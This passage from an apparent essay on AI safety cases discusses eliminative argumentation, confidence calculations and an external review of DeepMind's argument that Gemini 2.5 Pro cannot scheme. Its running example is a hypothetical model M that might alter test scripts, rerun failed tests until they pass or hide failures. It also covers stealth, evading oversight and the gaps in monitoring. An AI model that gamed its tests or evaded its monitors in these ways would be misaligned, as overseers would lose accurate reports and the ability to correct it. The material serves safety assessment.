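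In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein draw the doubts in a diagram called a confidence map. Doubts about a claim or an inference begin with "unless", and doubts about evidence begin with "but". The diagram also shows the rule behind each inference, so that people can challenge it. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities, and the rule is "If results of a review reveal no ambiguities, keypad markings are unambiguous". Someone could doubt the evidence ("but the reviewed design is not the current design") or the rule ("unless the review process was deficient").

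Another piece of evidence is a set of logs showing no user errors. The logs could be inaccurate, there could have been too few trials, or the users or conditions could have been unusual. Only the most specific doubts count towards the total, since they replace the general ones above them. Four of the six doubts counted for this claim have been answered, and the doubts about unusual users and unusual conditions remain, so confidence is 4|6. A branch ends when people judge that no further doubt about it is credible.

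Here is how M's staff might apply the method to C, taken in its simpler form, that M causes no serious damage in use.

| Doubt about C | Answer | Doubt about the answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless M alters a test script | M has lost permission to edit the scripts | But the change is not in force on every server | Eliminated: staff checked each server |
| Unless M repeats failed tests until they pass | The test software records every run | But M can run tests without that software | Eliminated: staff blocked the other route |
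| Unless M deletes a result for good | M cannot reach the backups | But nobody has tried to restore one | Open |
| Unless copies of M do damage in combination | A one-month trial of forty copies found none | Unless problems take longer than a month to develop | Open |

The rule that leads from these answers to C is "if M does none of these four things, it causes no serious damage". This rule is subject to a fifth doubt, "unless M can cause serious damage in some other way", which is also open. Staff have therefore eliminated two of the five doubts.

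### Why elimination does not close the gap

The last doubt on that list matters most for the question of whether the argument establishes C. Let D1 to Dn be the ways in which the staff think C could be false. Showing that all of them are false establishes C only with this premise:

if none of D1 to Dn is true, then C is true

Any statement "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P", which logicians call its contrapositive. The premise therefore means exactly the same as:

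if C is false, then at least one of D1 to Dn is true

In other words, the list contains every way C could be false. A split by hazard needs this same completeness side-claim.

Suppose the staff had refuted the other three doubts about C but had never thought of repeated tests. M could still have repeated failed tests until they passed and given the release meeting a wrong result, so C could be false even though every listed doubt had been refuted. The positive argument, with subclaims such as "M does not alter a test script", fails in the same situation. Turning each subclaim into a doubt and refuting it therefore does not close any of the original gaps.

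The rules of Assurance 2.0 are consistent with this. Suppose somebody proved that the light's switch and wiring would last as long as the bulb. All three possibilities for future failure would then be false. But the defeater above them would still be unsupported, because a step joined by "or" can show that the claim above it is true but not that it is false. This is right, since the light might fail for another reason, such as a faulty fuse. To refute the defeater, the writer would need a reason to think that nothing else could make the light fail.

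Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), who support eliminative argumentation, acknowledge in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the claim with the question of whether all doubts have been identified. They want a further argument on that question, for instance that experienced people used a systematic method, and they expect some doubt to remain even then. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues record, as a doubt about the top-level rule, that some relevant design errors may not have been identified.

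This is a bigger problem for some subjects than others. A similar doubt, "Not all basic blocks have been identified", applies to the program with four blocks, but the program's text is finite and software can list its blocks. No text lists everything M could do to the company's research. Adding "M causes damage in some other way" to the doubts about C would make the list complete by definition, but only by creating another "everything else" branch.

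### Evidence that it helps against confirmation bias

If the logic is the same, the benefit must come from how the method changes people's behavior. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. Someone who has to list reasons the aircraft might be unsafe will find it harder to do this.

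*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) is the most detailed report from industry. BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016, it prepared six safety cases for the operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, QNX added eliminative argumentation and found more than twenty problems it had previously missed. It could fix some at once, but others would take time, so it submitted thirteen formal requests to the certification body, acknowledging a problem in each and setting out a plan to resolve it.

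One problem involved automated checks of new code. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review, and they said they did when asked. A random sample of reviews seemed to confirm this. QNX then asked whether they could think of any time the results had not been published. Some programmers replied that when a reviewer asked for corrections, the results for the corrected code did not always appear. They had been uneasy about this for some time, but it had seemed too minor to report.

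This is encouraging, but it is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. A fresh look by any method might have found some of the twenty problems. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, although they had not. The reworded question may also have helped more than the notation did, and a company can ask that question without adopting eliminative argumentation.

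Hobbs describes in detail three problems that QNX found. Two were false claims about the company's procedures. Programmers did not always publish the results of the checks, and QNX did not always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on time. The third was mainly a doubt about a step in the argument. QNX was testing its software by deliberately introducing faults, but these faults did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use. The report is therefore better evidence that the method exposes false subclaims than that it exposes missing ones.

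Although Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, they cite two other reports of successful use of the method on real systems. Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce described their experience as practitioners in a 2020 paper, and Laure Millet and others reported in 2023 on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These reports suggest that the method is practical for large and complicated systems. Testing whether it reveals more gaps than a positive argument with defeaters would require similar teams to apply the two methods to the same system.

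### Objections to counting doubts

The counting measure is harder to defend than the method. Graydon mainly objects that it gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight. He imagines test results offered as evidence that some software meets a safety requirement. One doubt is that engineers tested the wrong version, and another is that random memory errors altered the test report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either doubt gives 1|2, but eliminating the first should reassure a reviewer much more.

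Cohen's original system avoided this problem. He put the tests for a given kind of hypothesis in a fixed order, starting with the factor most likely to prove it wrong, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis graded 3|5 had therefore passed every test that one graded 2|5 had passed, plus one more. The grades were ranks, and Cohen did not allow adding them or comparing them across kinds of hypothesis. The doubts in a safety argument have no such order, so a higher count can go with a weaker argument.

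The count also depends on how people divide up the doubts. In the program with four blocks, the single test eliminates three of four doubts if the doubts are about blocks, but one of two if they are about the program's two routes. M's staff could use this to raise their confidence without changing anything about M. If the company has ten servers, they could split the doubt about permissions into one doubt per server, and their confidence would rise from 2|5 to 11|14.

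Goodenough and colleagues have replied to both objections. On triviality, they say that developers would leave out doubts with little impact, just as they leave negligible hazards out of a safety case. Graydon answers that two honest analysts could still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. He accepts that most doubts might be similar enough for the count to be useful, but says that nobody has tested this. He recommends that researchers say it is untested when they write about the measure, and stop calling it Baconian probability.

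The other reply is that people should look at the doubts that remain instead of the ratio. This deals with the ten servers, because M's staff have three open doubts both before and after the change. But a team that searches hard will find more open doubts than a team that hardly searches, so if the company rewarded a low number, its staff would have a reason to stop looking. The list of open doubts is much more useful than its length. From M's list, a decision-maker can see that an untested backup takes an afternoon to fix, whereas the possibility of some other kind of damage may never go away.

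### Confidence that changes over time

The state of a doubt can change after a company submits its safety case. Diemert and colleagues propose writing rules in advance for how new evidence will affect confidence. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting program contains a defect. Code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that it does not, and adding a formal proof gives high confidence. These levels are engineers' judgements, and writing the rule down lets others see them and object.

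They also apply the idea to part of an argument about air traffic control, based on their experience with a system that Raytheon Canada built for Canada's air navigation service. Each aircraft has an identifying code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share one, a controller could see the altitude of the wrong aircraft. One item of evidence is a set of simulations based on real operations. In the example, confidence in the simulations' coverage is low because there is not yet an analysis showing that they cover the known hazardous situations. This low confidence passes up the tree, so the argument cannot yet resolve the doubt about incoming aircraft with high confidence. The engineers can also see which evidence would help.

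M's company could write a rule that raises confidence in W2, the side-claim about copies working together, from low to moderate after three months of monitored use without damage. But the decision whether to deploy M comes before those three months, so the evidence they provide can justify continuing or stopping, but not the original decision.

Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, develops Certus, a method for arguments that change in this way. People express their belief in words, such as "very high", and a small programming language combines these judgements up the tree. The result can depend on which evidence is available and on the current values of performance indicators. The language can also represent defeaters. M's staff could use Certus to lower their belief in W1 (that readers would notice any sabotage in testing) whenever the readers catch fewer than 90 of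 100 planted examples. Diemert tested properties such as the method's stability and scalability and applied it in a case study. But an indicator can only track a doubt that somebody has recorded. If the staff had never thought of repeated tests, M could go on hiding failures while the calculated belief in C stayed high.

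## Putting numbers on remaining doubt and deciding when to stop

The staff at M's company have repaired their argument, searched for missing hazards and recorded the doubts they could not remove. Whoever decides about deployment will want to know how much doubt is left. If the staff could justify a probability, it would be more useful than a count of eliminated doubts. The count doesn't measure how much doubt is left, because it gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight.

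Top claim C puts the chance of serious damage at no more than 1 in 100. That figure is easy to confuse with confidence in C, which is the probability that C is true. Barrett and colleagues, who analysed the seven-day shutdown claim, illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty. When the forecaster predicts sun, listeners should have 95% confidence in that claim.

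A developer can therefore make a strong claim and admit some doubt about it, or make a weaker claim that includes a number and be more confident in it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend including the number in the claim if the number matters to the decision, because the argument then has to justify it. The arithmetic is easier to follow when the claim has no number, so the examples below mostly use the claim that M causes no serious damage.

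### The sum of doubts and the product rule

Doubt in a claim is the probability that it is false, or one minus the confidence in it. Suppose that some premises, including the side-claim, together entail a claim. If the claim is false, at least one premise must be false too, so:

doubt in the claim ≤ probability that at least one premise is false

Adding the separate doubts gives an upper limit, as it did for the chances of damage in two quarters:

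doubt in the claim ≤ doubt in premise 1 + doubt in premise 2 + … + doubt in premise n

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the sum of doubts. The bound holds however the premises are related, but it equals the probability that some premise is false only if no two premises can be false at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum is exact if the doubts are independent. Two independent premises can both be false, and the sum counts that overlap twice.

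The product rule multiplies the confidences instead. This gives the probability that all the premises are true if they are independent. With two premises at 90% each, the sum of doubts gives at least 80% and the product rule gives 81%. The true figure depends on how the premises are related:

| Relation between the two premises | Probability that both are true |
|---|---|
| They are never false together | 80% |
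| They are independent | 81% |
| They are always false together | 90% |

Bloomfield and Rushby expect any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two rules, but in the last row the answer is well above both. That row resembles one of their own examples, in which a computer separates its tasks in time and in memory. The same core program may enforce both separations, so one fault could defeat both. The product rule errs on the safe side in such cases. It is slightly too optimistic if the company has the staff to do only one of two checks properly, because then one premise tends to be true when the other is false.

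Assessors can avoid assuming independence by asking for the probability of W2 given W1. Multiplying that by the probability of W1 gives exactly the probability that both are true. Bloomfield and Rushby think people already assess each premise of a sound argument as if the others were true, but it would be safer to ask them outright, "If W1 is true, how confident are you in W2?"

### One weak side-claim

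Suppose the staff list five hazards and, for each one, are 99% confident that M will cause no serious damage through it. If they were certain that the list was complete, the doubts would add up to 5%, so their confidence in the simple claim would be at least 95%. The product rule gives 95.1%.

But the staff are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the list is complete. The total doubt is then 15%, two thirds of it from the side-claim, and confidence is at least 85%, or 85.6% by the product rule.

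If more testing cut the doubt about every hazard from 1% to 0.1%, the lower bound would rise from 85% to 89.5%. Halving the doubt about completeness instead would raise it to 90%. Another search for hazards may therefore be more useful than a large programme of tests on the known ones.

Very strict limits on doubt soon become unrealistic. If the doubt in a claim must be at most 1 in 10,000 and the claim rests on 20 premises, dividing that doubt evenly leaves 5 in a million for each premise. Nobody can judge a premise such as "staff would have noticed any sabotage" that precisely. Checking whether a person's judgements were that reliable would take hundreds of thousands of similar judgements with known answers.

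Confidence also falls quickly in large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 99%, which gives 96% for the claim above. If each of those four premises rests on a similar step, and the pattern continues until the argument has four levels, there are 256 premises at the bottom. The product rule then gives 7% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero. Both results depend only on the bottom premises, whatever the shape of the tree above them.

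Both rules give lower bounds on confidence (the product rule only if the premises are independent), since a claim can be true even if a premise is false. A result of 7% therefore doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that modern aircraft are very safe even though such calculations would give little confidence in them. They suggest that the calculations leave out how aircraft work. A flight control system recalculates many times a second, so it usually corrects a small error almost at once.

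### What happens if the step has a gap

The derivation assumed that the premises entail the claim. Without that assumption, the inequality needs another term:

doubt in the claim ≤ sum of the doubts in the premises + probability that all the premises are true and the claim is false

In a deductive step, the last term is zero. If a premise is missing, the term could be almost any size, and people who haven't noticed the gap will leave the term out. In the original argument, which has only A and B, 99% confidence in each seems to give at least 98% confidence that M causes no serious damage, but the true figure is close to zero if forty copies are almost certain to lose the error runs.

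Adding the missing premises makes the argument much better but lowers its confidence figure. If the staff add W1 and W2 at 95% each, the lower bound drops from an apparent 98% to 88%, because the earlier calculation treated both premises as certain. A company that rewarded high confidence figures would encourage its staff to leave premises out.

Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result, for example to give credit for a well-justified step. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. An assessor who raises a result from 88% to 95% by judgement should at least have to write down why.

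### From confidence to a chance of damage

Combining test results with confidence that a system has no serious fault gives an estimate of how likely it is to fail. For M, a fault would be any habit that could cause serious damage. Suppose that before looking at the test results, the staff are 90% sure M has no such habit.

If M does have such a habit, the risk depends on how often it causes damage. A habit that caused damage in one task out of ten would have shown up in 2,000 test tasks, provided staff noticed the damage. One that caused damage once in a billion tasks would hardly matter over 20,000 tasks. The dangerous frequencies are in between. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from work by Strigini and Povyakalo, assumes the frequency that gives the worst prediction.

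For M, the worst frequency is about one task in 8,000. On that assumption, after 2,000 clean test tasks there is about a 93% chance that the next 20,000 will also cause no serious damage. The remaining 7% risk is seven times the limit in C. To get it down to 1%, the staff would have to be about 98.6% sure that M had no dangerous habit before seeing any test results. The tests help, but most of the confidence has to come from the rest of the argument.

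The calculation also assumes that each task is a separate chance of failure under the same conditions as in testing. The vanishing error runs violate this assumption because they arise only when copies work together.

### Twelve proposals for quantifying confidence

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which link statements in a diagram and calculate how the probability of each depends on the others. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence. The last used weighted averages.

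Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's example. They then changed the inputs to create an extreme case, keeping the original weights and rules as far as possible so that they couldn't be accused of misusing the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for a test. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed.

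One of the failures concerned completeness. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a Bayesian network for an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. In their example, 85% confidence that the hazard analysis was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in completeness:

| Confidence that the hazard analysis is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
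|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone almost certain that the analysis had missed hazards would still be 86% confident that the system was safe. A decision-maker who saw only that figure would not know that the argument had lost one of its main supports.

In another method, by Ayoub and colleagues, good evidence about some hazards can offset bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway took an argument with 21 hazards and replaced strong evidence about one of them with evidence that was almost worthless. The score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

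The proposals came with little evidence that they worked. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to set up the method and to judge it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system without strong, direct evidence that the results can be trusted. They suggested checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They also doubted that some of the methods would be practical for arguments with thousands of steps. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence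 Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines how such methods scale.

### Does Assurance 2.0 meet the criticism?

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods failed because people used them to judge simultaneously whether an argument was sound and how much confidence it deserved. In Assurance 2.0, people settle soundness first and only then calculate a probability.

This deals with the worst examples. An argument whose hazard analysis was almost certainly incomplete would fail the soundness check, so nobody would calculate a probability for it. Even if somebody did, the product rule would give at most 0.1%, whereas the Bayesian network gave 86%. Good evidence about twenty hazards also can't offset bad evidence about another, because every doubt adds to the total.

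How people divide up hazards can still affect the result. If staff who are 99% confident about one hazard split it into ten narrower ones and write 99% for each, the lower bound falls from 99% to 90%. Consistent assessors would assign less doubt to each narrower hazard, but people who use 99% to mean "very sure" may not.

The more general criticism, that nobody has shown the numbers to be trustworthy, still stands. Assurance 2.0 relies on people to supply probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that these may vary greatly between assessors. They planned to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were ready, and acknowledged that their reply needed confirmation. They give little weight to the absolute values and recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. That is sensible, but they thereby concede most of what Graydon and Holloway said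 about deployment decisions.

Another response is to stop calculating probabilities. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, argue that a probability doesn't show how much the person who gave it knew. Two people may both say 90%, one based on years of data and the other on a guess. Hafver and colleagues would call a bottom-level claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent, clear, from a trusted source and obtained by a sound method, or if somebody can reliably control whether the claim holds. Otherwise, it is uncertain. If the side-claim of a step is false or uncertain, the claim above it is uncertain too, whether the subclaims are true, false or uncertain.

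This prevents averaging from hiding a weak completeness side-claim. But if the side-claim is true, their rule gives the claim the same value as its subclaims, so a false subclaim makes the claim false. That inference is a fallacy unless the subclaims are equivalent to the claim, as the case of M altering scripts in testing showed. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real systems. For a frontier model, it might well return "uncertain" for almost everything, which would be accurate but would not help anyone choose what to investigate first.

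### Numbers for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied the rules of Assurance 2.0 to their seven-day shutdown claim. This small part of a safety case needs seven probabilities. Each of the three subclaims needs one probability for its evidence and one for a side-claim about that evidence. The seventh is for the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

With seven illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the product rule gave 17% and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% by either rule, each value would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in predictions about a company's behavior. A full safety case would also need many more premises.

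Barrett and colleagues also tried a new way to obtain probabilities, based on the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They replaced the experts with fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the estimates were close together. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

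The panel was better calibrated than users of the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 of the site's questions whose answers were already known. Good calibration means, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was justified. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The eighth was 19%, for the defeater that models scheme and get around the fine-tuning used to draw out their abilities.

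Ten repetitions of the whole process gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. But fifty copies of one model have the same training, so they can all give the same wrong answer. Giving extra weight to steady answers could even favour copies that don't respond to good arguments. Models from 2026 forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but a good record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that they can judge whether a model is scheming, since nobody may ever learn the answer. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

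Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 engineers who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. In 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still described its Robot-Corp safety case as too immature to assess confidence or residual doubt.

The numbers are easier to defend as a guide to what to work on. In the seven-day example, refuting a doubt about how fast staff detect attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting a doubt about the emergency shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues propose a score that adds this gain to the probability that the doubt is justified, then divides by the effort of investigating it. The gains are 0.08 and 0.03, but the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, so the gains barely affect the score unless the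 user changes the weights. Their procedure puts any doubt about the logic of a step first, whatever its score.

### Indefeasibility as a stopping rule

If no number can show that the work is finished, the company needs another reason to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility, which means examining the argument so well that no credible new information would change the decision. People must have identified and considered the doubts, but some can remain if people judge them too minor to matter.

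Indefeasibility is a judgement, and the people making it may be wrong. Before anyone thought of repeated tests, M's staff could have sincerely believed that no credible doubt remained. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that fallible humans cannot know an argument's premises to be true, but they say elsewhere that indefeasibility is lost if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, that standard would be impossible to meet for a frontier model, so in practice the rule has to mean that a serious search has stopped finding doubts that would change the decision.

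A company can check whether its search for doubts is nearly complete by bringing in a reviewer from another field and seeing whether the new doubts are minor or require changes to the argument. It can also compare lists of doubts that reviewers drew up separately, though reviewers with the same blind spots will make the search look more complete than it is. The people who wrote the argument should not make the final judgement, particularly if they have a launch date to meet, because it becomes easier to dismiss a doubt as not credible as the date approaches.

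The standard also depends on the decision. A doubt that would rule out running forty copies for six months may not rule out running four copies for one month without write access to the archive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe similar reasoning for aircraft. When a new type enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first few planes for the first few months, and a clean record then supports flying a larger fleet for longer. This approach works for M only if the first month would reveal problems. Four copies may never produce the combination of actions that loses the error runs, so the company would need separate evidence before running forty.

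### Which doubts a company can accept

A residual doubt needs an estimate of its risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts into three levels:

- Significant: the doubt exceeds the acceptable risk by itself. The developer has to remove it or reduce it.
- Minor: the doubt is acceptable by itself, but many like it might not be. Ten could be tolerable and a hundred too many.
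- Negligible: all the doubts of this kind together are still below the limit.

If each minor doubt about M adds a 0.05% chance of serious damage, ten of them would use up half of the 1% that C allows, and a hundred could add up to five times the limit. Each doubt will look harmless to the person who accepts it, so somebody has to keep a running total.

If a reviewer suspects that the subclaims do not entail the claim, Bloomfield and Rushby say the developer must investigate and settle the matter rather than accept it as a residual doubt. They do allow a known exception with a limited risk, such as a third fault in a system designed to withstand two. People can estimate how often a third fault will occur, but not the harm from a step that might be wrong.

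Their confidence calculation leaves out residual doubts, on the assumption that the risk is insignificant. A decision-maker who reads that confidence in the simple claim is at least 85% should therefore ask which residual doubts the staff have accepted in addition to the remaining 15% of doubt.

Barrett and colleagues found that this approach does not work for unknown harms. The cyber template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, and some doubt will remain about whether it can. To accept that doubt, the developer must estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do, but nobody knows what the attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause. For M, the company could help guard against unlisted hazards by keeping backups that M cannot reach and having a person repeat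 the most important safety tests before each release decision.

### Writing down the decision and when to reopen it

Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators to finish with a written "sentencing statement". The evaluators state whether they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, or find the safety case insufficient to decide. They also state that they understand the system and its context, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and have explored doubts and considered their own biases. They should also identify what evidence could disprove their conclusion.

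This last item is the most useful because it commits the evaluators before they know what will happen. For example, if they write "We would withdraw approval if any copy of M ran a safety test without the software that records every run," staff can check each week whether this has happened. They couldn't do the same with "We considered all relevant risks," which would be true after almost any review.

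The same item can become a list of events that reopen the safety case. The company might adopt these:

| Event | Premise in doubt | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates M | B, since the tests were on version 3 | Repeat the tests before switching versions |
| The company wants to run sixty copies | W2, since the trial used forty | Run a new trial with sixty |
| M gains write access to the archive | Nothing M saved earlier makes the new access dangerous | Read or delete the shared notes first |
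| Another company reports a kind of damage not on the list | The list of hazards is complete | Check whether M could do the same |
| An accepted problem occurs more often than expected | The residual doubt is minor | Estimate its risk again |
| 30 June 2027 arrives | C covers no later date | Stop, or make a new argument |

Staff can plan for the changes they control, such as an update to M, and need not approve them until the new evidence is ready. Incidents are harder to plan for because the company may be slow to learn of them. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip, and M could affect several release decisions during a delay that long. The company should decide how often people will read M's records and how soon they must report a problem.

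It should also decide in advance whether M keeps working while they investigate. A new defeater reopens the safety case, but somebody still has to switch M off. One doubt about the seven-day claim was that managers under pressure to keep a system running would not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee that decision. M's company could let its head of security pause all forty copies without first asking the research teams whose deadlines depend on them.

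## Testing an argument that a model is unable to scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm, whether or not it shared its developers' aims. Researchers call this an inability argument. A control argument relies instead on safeguards that would stop a model if it tried to do harm, and an alignment argument relies on the model having acceptable aims.

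DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned AI cannot cause severe harm unless it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the AI runs in.

DeepMind appealed to expert consensus to show that harm requires awareness, and compared AI systems with employees to show that it requires stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding its actions as those people.

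The second branch rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness. In the stealth tests, a model pursues a devious objective while trying not to raise suspicion. Most of the awareness tests check whether the model notices that its own settings prevent it from finishing a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did badly on the awareness tests. DeepMind also judged it worse than people at stealth, although *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that it did better than people on two of the five tests.

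### The form of the argument

The argument needs only three statements:

- H: The model can cause severe harm in this deployment.
- S: It has top human-level stealth.
- A: It has basic situational awareness.

It then runs:

1. H implies (S and A).
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

If H were true, S and A would both be true by the first premise, but at least one of them is false by the second. So H must be false if the premises are true. The argument is valid and needs no side-claim at this step. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise or show that a letter changes meaning within the argument.

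The second premise is easier to defend, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. If there is a 10% chance that it has the stealth and a 5% chance that it has the awareness, the chance that it has both is at most 5%. The first premise combines two claims, that harm needs stealth and that harm needs awareness. If each has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that the premise is false could be as high as 40%. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which no test of Gemini can establish.

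### The external review

Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining this safety case with Assurance 2.0. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), lists twenty defeaters and marks ten as doubts DeepMind had already raised.

| Fault | Defeaters | Already named by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim is wider than the argument | 1 | 0 |
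| Harm may not need both abilities | 11 | 5 |
| The test evidence is weak | 6 | 5 |
| Tests of the model may not apply to the deployed system | 2 | 0 |

DeepMind's own ten doubts were about its comparison between AI systems and employees and about the quality of its tests. None of them challenged the claim that harm needs situational awareness. The reviewers also complained that side-claims were missing, but they listed this separately, among departures from the Assurance 2.0 format.

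### A top claim wider than the argument

DeepMind's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". But most of the paper is about severe harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the weaker wording "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers asked DeepMind about the claim and understood that the broad wording was deliberate. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

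Read literally, the claim covers much more than scheming, including harm from a model that openly pursues a goal it picked up by accident in training, and from many copies that fail in the same way at once. The reviewers point out that one of DeepMind's own sources, a paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

DeepMind could fix this by redefining H as "the model can cause severe harm by scheming". The first premise would then be much more plausible, since it is hard to pursue an aim covertly without some idea of who might object. But the argument would no longer cover mistakes or misuse, so a company would need separate arguments about those before calling the model safe to use.

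DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers chose to count a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

### Does harm need both abilities?

The reviewers checked the sources behind the appeal to expert consensus. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the view that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. Other papers that DeepMind cites measure awareness without identifying a dangerous level. The reviewers conclude that these sources show at most that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, which is weaker than the claim DeepMind needs. A model that could never have worked out where it is running may also learn this from its instructions during deployment.

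The case for stealth depends on three assumptions: that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop insiders from causing severe harm, that companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertions.

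DeepMind itself had given reasons to doubt the other two assumptions. AI agents work faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm. They may also write code that no reviewer fully understands, and companies have economic reasons to oversee them less closely. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which adds to the doubt about human oversight.

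To support its first premise, DeepMind needs to give enough reason to think that a model without top human-level stealth couldn't cause severe harm. These objections show that it has not done so, though they do not prove that such a model could cause severe harm.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million.

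CrowdStrike is a counterexample to the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it is not a counterexample by their definition. It would be under a low enough threshold, and DeepMind did not specify a threshold.

Nobody at either company intended the damage, so how strong these examples are depends on what H means. If H covers any severe harm, the CrowdStrike incident shows that people can cause it without stealth, and DeepMind would have to explain why AI systems are different. If H covers only harm through scheming, the example is much weaker, because CrowdStrike's staff were not hiding anything and the incident cannot show how much stealth someone with bad intentions would have needed.

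The incident has some bearing on scheming, because the checks that failed were supposed to catch bad updates whatever their cause, and they might have missed a deliberate fault too. But companies make huge numbers of changes, and an occasional disastrous accident among them doesn't tell us how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

Refuting the claim about people leaves the premise "Harm needs stealth" unsupported, but the premise could still be true of AI systems for some other reason. Neither incident is evidence about whether harm needs situational awareness.

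### Replacing "or" with "and"

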